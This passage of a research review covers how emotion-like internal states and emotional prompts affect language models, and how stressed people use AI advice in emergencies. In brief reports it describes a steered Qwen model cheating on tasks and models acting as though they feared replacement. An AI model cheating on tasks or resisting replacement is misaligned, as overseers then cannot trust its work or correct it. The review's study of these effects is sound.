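| Arousal | +3, 4.7% | −3, 21.7% | +3, 16.7% |
| Dominance | Varies with difficulty, up to 14.5% | +6, 68.3% | +3, 28.0% |

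When each dimension of mood was tested separately, the agent did best with settings that were slightly unhappy, fairly alert and confident. No single mood was best for everything, since calm improved safety and excitement improved the agent's success. The most dominant settings also made the model safer, but partly because it kept answering that it could not help.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several settings and reported the best, and the best of several noisy results is partly luck. The inverted U's resemblance to the curve from research on human stress is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since pushing a network hard enough in almost any direction eventually damages its answers. A control experiment gives stronger evidence that the features linked to emotion mattered more than arbitrary ones. When Sun and colleagues steered randomly chosen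 features instead, performance varied 70.9% less.

*Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (July 2026), which induced emotions through text, found much less. The experiment prompted four open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, to imagine a scene that would evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety, without naming the emotion. The models then played the Iowa Gambling Task with the scene still in the conversation, using one of three methods to record and reflect on earlier rounds. The experiment ran 18 games for each combination.

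On average, the induced emotions did not significantly change how well the models played, and none reliably helped. However, anger made one version of Qwen2.5-7B settle on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier, while in the same set-up it made the larger GPT-oss-20b explore more and settle later. With 12 combinations of model and set-up, a few differences could be due to chance, but the 11-round shift probably is not (P = 0.0003). Settling early did not reliably lead to worse choices in the game, though it would be a weakness in an emergency, when the first reports are often wrong.

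### Frightened users and threats

People in an emergency may well write to a language model in panic. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of putting a short emotional sentence before questions from six standard tests, including one of medical knowledge. Accuracy usually changed very little. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 94.97% of school mathematics problems without the sentence and 95.07% with a fearful one. Rewording the problems themselves to express fear lowered accuracy to 92.80%. On the medical questions, changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little difference. Effects were larger and less predictable on questions about social situations.

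Some users threaten a model or promise it money in the hope of a better answer. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that neither tactic has a meaningful effect on overall performance on difficult academic tests. Answers to individual questions sometimes changed a great deal, but nobody could predict which ones, so someone with only one question can't know beforehand whether either tactic will affect the answer.

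*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) used the real cases of 67 patients with an unruptured aneurysm, a bulge in a brain artery. A team of specialists had already chosen between treatment and observation for each patient. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave advice five times on every version of a case. In one version the patient described the facts neutrally. In another the patient was also anxious about having treatment, and in a third the patient was anxious about going without it.

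Most advice stayed the same when the patient became anxious. Of the recommendations that changed, 10 moved to match the specialists' choice and 18 did not. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, an imbalance at least this large would occur about 18% of the time, so the finding that anxiety makes models less likely to agree with experts is tentative. A clearer effect was that Claude switched from recommending treatment to giving no firm recommendation in ten cases when the patient feared it, and never switched the other way. This isn't necessarily an error, because doctors should also consider a patient's wishes when the medical arguments are finely balanced. These cases were not emergencies either, since patients with an unruptured aneurysm usually have time to decide.

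Most of these tests used a single message, whereas pressure in an emergency builds up. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer. Another model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. After eight turns, more than 70% of conversations with Google's Gemma-3-27B contained strong negative emotion (a score of 5 or more). Gemini models also showed distress, but the share was below 1% for the Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo models tested. The average frustration score for Gemma's replies rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, an increase that a single-message test would not have measured.

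### Calming text and training

In two studies, calming text reduced language models' expressions of distress but did not eliminate them. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) found that traumatic stories raised GPT-4's self-reported anxiety and that mindfulness exercises lowered it, though not to its original level. Self-reports are weak evidence of an internal state, because a model that has just processed a traumatic story may simply continue in the same tone. Soligo and colleagues told Gemma that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible would also be a success. In three-turn conversations, its average frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more.

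Training worked far better. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, one frustrated and one calm, to prefer the calm one. Across all their tests, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the model did no worse in mathematics, science or reasoning. But the training didn't teach the model to recover from distress. When the researchers made it continue a reply that was already very distressed, 38% of the continuations still scored 5 or more. The researchers measured how frustrated Gemma sounded, not whether it made worse decisions.

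Anthropic warns that training a model to sound calm could teach it to mask its internal states. The steered Claude's composed reasoning shows that calm wording does not prove a calm state. Soligo and colleagues checked for this masking in Gemma and found that internal signs of negative emotion had also decreased, though more capable models might respond differently.

### Is it an emotion?

Critics accept most of these measurements but dispute what to call them. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the strongest evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. A historian can have a detailed concept of panic without panicking, and a model needs a concept of panic to write about frightened people.

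Goldenberg and Gross expect an emotion to reorganise how the whole system works, though they do not require a body or conscious feelings. In a frightened person, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the urge to escape grows, and these changes last throughout the episode. A language model's computation has the same fixed structure for every token, whatever the situation. They add that human emotions don't have one consistent pattern in the brain, so a stable "fear" direction in a model looks more like the meaning of a word than like fear.

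Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour modelled on that of emotional people, and say that it implies no feelings. They also found that the model's internal patterns for emotions are mostly local. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the pattern for "afraid" tracks the character's fear and may then fade. However, the model can still use everything earlier in the conversation, so a state can affect later answers without staying active in between.

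Later results meet part of Goldenberg and Gross's demand. In Qwen, "task badness" rose over the ten turns before the model cheated and fell afterwards. Strengthening it made the model give up on honest solutions sooner. Together, these results look like a change in motivation that lasts for an episode. Sun and colleagues report that strong arousal tended to make their model stop reasoning early, which resembles a rushed decision. Neither study showed that attention narrows, and researchers produced both changes in behaviour by steering the models.

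The artificiality of steering is a more practical objection. As Qwen approached a cheat, "task badness" rose naturally from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of its activations. The moderate steering dose was 25%, roughly ten times that rise:

25 / (6.1 − 3.8) ≈ 11

Steering can therefore show that a state can change behaviour, but it exaggerates the state's effect in ordinary use. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues accept that natural variation in the state probably explains only part of the cheating. Unsteered runs provide some evidence that this variation matters, since the state rose beforehand in 85% of the runs where the model cheated. But the state alone was a poor predictor of cheating, because in 73% of the runs without cheating it also reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs.

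In a crisis, it matters more whether a change in a model's emotion-like state changes its decisions than what that state is called. The models tested cannot be relied on to stay unaffected, though ordinary emotional wording usually has a small effect.

### How this differs from human stress

A language model has no stress hormones and no body to protect, and it doesn't tire during a night shift. When it behaves in tests as though it feared being replaced, the behavior probably comes from training text about people and characters who feared for their lives.

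Pressure reaches a language model through text, whether from a user, an instruction or the record of its own failures. Deadlines reversed the results of two models in Payne's nuclear games, although single sentences about danger had little effect on most models in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. Pressure that comes through text should also be easier to remove than the stress hormones in a fire commander's blood, which he cannot clear. An operator can start a new conversation without the earlier failures. But the record of those failures may contain information needed for the next decision, and deleting it could lead the model to repeat the same mistake.

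## Experiments on people and AI deciding together

In most proposals for AI in emergencies, a person makes the final decision. An AI that is right nine times out of ten then helps only if a stressed person can spot its one mistake in time. Few researchers have tested how people under stress use AI advice. Many more have tested calm people or people with a deadline, and their results show that combining human and AI judgement is hard even without stress.

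### Do pairs beat the better partner?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, by a g of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

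People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
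| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who are poor at it reject good advice and accept bad advice almost at random. If stress weakens experts' judgement, it may also weaken their ability to judge the AI's advice, though these experiments did not test that.

Most of the AI in that analysis predated today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (−0.35), although only 171 comparisons could be used for the second result. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some figures may be wrong. Still, the two analyses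 agree even though they have almost no studies in common.

The averages cover tasks from creative writing to medical decisions. For emergencies, the most relevant breakdown is by type of task. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did worse than the better partner alone when people had to choose among fixed options (−0.27), as they do in triage. Pairs did slightly better than either partner alone when people had to create something (0.19), but that gain could be due to chance.

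### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can lead a nurse to overlook a deteriorating patient because no alarm went off, or to give a drug because the computer wrongly recommended it. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore correct advice, as dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial sometimes did. Blomberg and colleagues also found that dispatchers gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of the calls with an alert and 61.9% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

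An experiment with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries measured both tendencies. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), the physicians answered each of 16 written questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The physicians answered 521 of the 736 questions correctly on their own. According to the published counts, if they had then always followed the AI's advice, they would have corrected 171 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 48 right answers to wrong ones.

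always following the AI = (521 − 48 + 171) / 736 = 87.5%

always picking the right answer when either had it = (521 + 171) / 736 = 94.0%

The physicians did much better with the AI than without it, but they would have done better still by copying it every time. They failed to take its correct advice 61 times, and gave up a correct answer to follow its wrong advice 17 times.

The sources made the physicians more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong and none of its sources seemed to support it, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the supportive sources weren't assigned at random, but the gap is wide. These physicians had no deadline, and someone treating a patient in shock would have less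 time to notice that a source doesn't quite support the AI's answer.

Wrong advice did more damage in an experiment at Ohio State University with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. The participants looked at the vital signs and laboratory results of ten patients and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. According to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. Some participants also saw notes pointing out the relevant data, which could have alerted them to a wrong prediction, but the notes had very little effect compared with the red bar that displayed the AI's prediction.

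Explanations alone are therefore unlikely to protect people from bad advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but the researchers warn that other features of those experiments could be responsible.

### What a deadline changes

Time pressure is easier to create in an experiment than fear, and researchers have studied it more. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. Both times, half of the images had a time limit.

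A standard measure of reliance is the weight a person gives to advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 10 / 20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. People typically give other people's advice a weight of about 0.3. In Rosbach and colleagues' own statistical model, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the expert's first estimate, and its influence grew when time was short.

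The AI made the experts more accurate overall and reduced the harm from time pressure. But in about 7% of cases, an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of a wrong one from the AI. The time limit made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Relying more on a machine when time is short can be sensible, because people's own accuracy falls. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites an experiment in which people were nearly 90% accurate at comparing faces they saw for two seconds, but only about 60% accurate when they had a fifth of a second. A passport officer with that little time should trust a good program more than an officer who has a minute. The extra reliance is a bias only if it exceeds what the program's accuracy justifies.

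An automatic aid does not always offset the effects of time pressure. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, time pressure lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mostly because people missed more dangerous items. The aid also lowered accuracy slightly, from 88.3% without it to 86.3% with it.

Time pressure can also make people ignore machines. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for ambulance crews, adds that stress can lead people to reject correct solutions. Its review of earlier research suggests why the findings conflict. People tend to rely more on AI advice when they have little time to examine a situation before seeing it, but they evaluate the advice better and follow it less blindly when they have enough time afterwards. A deadline could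 therefore increase or decrease reliance, depending on which of these periods it shortens.

Designers can choose whether advice appears before or after a person gives an initial answer. If it appears first, the person has no independent judgement to compare it with, but *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people under time pressure decided significantly faster that way. Answering first did not fully protect people from overreliance, which still rose marginally under time pressure. Forming a view first is probably worth the delay for a paramedic with ten minutes, but it may not be possible for one with ten seconds.

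### Stress and trust in an AI adviser

People can stay calm under a deadline, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about acute stress. Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026), in *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, tried to induce stress directly. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, 36 people aged 18 to 32 read a text about a COVID-19 emergency and imagined themselves in it for three minutes. The text had mild, moderate and severe versions, and 12 people read each. The severe version raised negative emotions and skin conductance.

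The participants then made choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to stock. After each choice, an AI adviser called NAO recommended an option, and they could switch to it. Trust in NAO, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 3.7 in the high-stress group and 4.7 in the low-stress group. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed NAO.

The difference was in the opposite direction when people chose supplies for a group. Highly stressed people accepted 55% of the recommendations that contradicted their own choice, while the low-stress group accepted 30%. In interviews, six people in the high-stress group said they had relied on NAO more when other people's needs were at stake. One reported feeling unsure and assuming that an algorithm must know better.

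Twelve people per group are far too few to answer the question. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is about 1.2 standard deviations, and most effects of stress in the laboratory are much smaller. In the group-supplies task, a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the averages and spreads runs from 4 percentage points fewer acceptances under high stress to 54 points more. The finding on trust was statistically significant, but small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate its size.

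The experiment's questions had no right answers, so even with more people it could not have shown whether stress makes people use advice badly. It does give a reason not to rely on questionnaires about trust, because a person can report distrusting a machine and still follow its advice.

*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaborative Decision-Making in Emergencies* (*Human Factors*, 2026) proposes Relative Advantage Theory, a broader explanation of how people reach decisions with AI in an emergency. It offers initial evidence consistent with the theory's core assumptions. Such evidence can also fit rival explanations, so the theory is not yet a firm basis for designing an emergency system.

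### When the AI belongs to the attacker

Emergency professionals may face AI as an opponent as well as an adviser. *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025) tested how security professionals react to an AI opponent in a simulated crisis. According to the VCU Wilder School, where Christopher Whyte teaches, the scenario involved a foreign government interfering in an election using human hackers, hackers with some help from AI, or a campaign directed by an AI program.

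Participants who faced the AI-directed campaign doubted their training, hesitated and asked for more intelligence. Those in the other two groups mostly responded as they had been trained to. People who believed that AI could eventually replace their whole profession were an exception, acting rashly and taking risks that contradicted their training. Whyte could not assign that belief at random, so people who hold it may differ in other ways that explain their behaviour. The school reports almost 700 participants from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia, but the article's abstract mentions only Americans.

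The AI in this experiment was the threat, so participants had no recommendation to accept or reject. Their hesitation towards an unfamiliar enemy is weak evidence of how they would treat a friendly system. A second study by Whyte is more relevant because its AI was on the participants' side. According to the VCU Wilder School, military and policy professionals went through simulated crises with no AI, with AI as a decision aid, or with AI that had the authority to make decisions itself. They hesitated and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge, but behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis when it was an aid.

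Hesitation isn't necessarily a mistake, as Petrov's doubts about the missile alarm showed. Whyte's simulations show that giving AI more authority changes how professionals behave, but they don't show whether it makes their decisions worse.

### Nurses with a triage tool, and the public with a chatbot

Evidence from real emergency departments is more encouraging. TriageGO, a machine-learning tool, estimates an arriving patient's risk of needing intensive care, emergency surgery or a hospital bed. It recommends one of five urgency levels and explains why, but the nurse can choose a different level. Andrew Taylor and colleagues found that after three American departments began using it, nurses identified critically ill patients more accurately and patients moved through the department faster.

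*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), a later analysis of the same departments, compares the 180 days before the tool arrived with 180 days afterwards. The median visit fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292. After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attributed about 16 of those minutes to the tool. The time was saved because nurses sorted patients differently.

| Urgency level | Before | After |
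|---|---|---|
| High (1 and 2) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Middle (3) | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Low (4 and 5) | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Nurses who are unsure often put patients in the middle urgency level. With the tool, they put many more patients in the low-urgency levels, which have quicker treatment areas. The number of high-urgency patients hardly changed, while the total number of visits grew.

A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The departments introduced the tool between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was still changing who came to hospital. Some of the researchers behind the later analysis also work for the tool's maker. Nobody measured the nurses' stress, but they were working in crowded departments, so the result is more relevant to emergencies than a test in quiet conditions would be.

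Keeping a nurse in the decision does not always make it more accurate. At seven hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system, researchers compared forecasts by a model and by more than 500 emergency nurses of which patients would need admission. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that, across nearly 50,000 visits, adding the nurses' forecasts to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy. The study covered only forecasts of admission, so the nurses may still have noticed things that matter for treatment.

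Members of the public did far worse with AI than the triage nurses did. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, while others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them.

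Much of the model's knowledge was lost in the conversation. People left out important symptoms and did not always accept the model's correct suggestions. TriageGO avoids the first problem because it takes its data from the hospital's record. It also gives one recommendation, to a nurse who knows what an urgent patient looks like. The models in the trial dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. However, the participants were calm and healthy, with the symptoms written out in front of them. Someone whose child is struggling to breathe would have to observe and describe the symptoms while frightened.

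### Skills that fade without use

Handing work to a machine can also make people worse at doing it themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over routine work and leaves people the rare, difficult cases, which they have to handle with less practice. The Air France 447 pilots were in this position when the autopilot disconnected.

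Some skills fade more than others. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots need these thinking skills to decide whether the automation is right.

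A Polish study suggests that something similar can happen within months. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn, so the doctors may instead have become used to a machine pointing out what to look at.

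Short experiments on advice cannot detect this kind of harm. A hospital could see better results for years while its staff slowly lost the ability to manage during a power cut or a cyberattack. Regular practice without the AI would help, though results would be somewhat worse on those days.

### Three ways to divide the work

People who argue about keeping a person "in the loop" often overlook how much that person's task can vary. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Engineers can also let the AI act unless someone stops it, or give it full control of a few defined cases.

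| Division of work | What the person must do during the emergency | What can go wrong under stress |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Judge the situation and the advice, then act | The person follows bad advice, ignores good advice or decides too late |
| AI acts unless stopped | Watch the AI and intervene before it acts | The person notices an error too late, or stops a correct action |
| AI handles only defined cases | Handle every other case, and recognise when one has arisen | The AI hands over suddenly, or a case falls outside the definition unnoticed |

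Advice from an AI leaves the person in control but gives them more to think about. A commander has to keep the situation, the recommendation and the reasons for doubting it in mind at once, and stress does the most harm when people have a lot to remember. Advice therefore works much better for someone who has a few minutes to think and could manage without the AI than for a lay person in a panic.

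An AI that acts unless stopped is faster, and it still works if the person freezes. But the person has to spot an error and interrupt before a deadline the machine sets. More information on the screen may not help. Researchers at USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found that displays designed to make automation more transparent increased people's workload and made them worse at monitoring the system. This arrangement is reasonable where a needless action does little harm, as with Auto GCAS, the ground collision avoidance system in fighter jets. If the AI were about to fire a missile at an unidentified aircraft, a few seconds of confusion would count as approval.

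If the AI handles only cases defined in advance, engineers and managers can decide what it may do before a crisis, and nobody has to assess its reliability during one. TCAS works this way now that pilots must follow its instructions over a controller's. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain over the better of the two working alone (0.22) could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, studies with some division of labour did better than the rest. That comparison was exploratory, so it is a reason to try the approach but doesn't prove that it works.

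The difficulty comes at the limit of the AI's defined task, where a person has to take over. Air France 447's computers returned control to the pilots just when flying the aircraft became hardest, and Waymo's cars requested help all at once. A person who takes over needs enough warning to understand the situation and enough recent practice to deal with it. It must also be clear who is accountable for a mistake before or after the handover. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI agents that work with nurses, found only two evaluations in live use, and none that examined who is accountable after an AI error or how a harmed patient can obtain redress.
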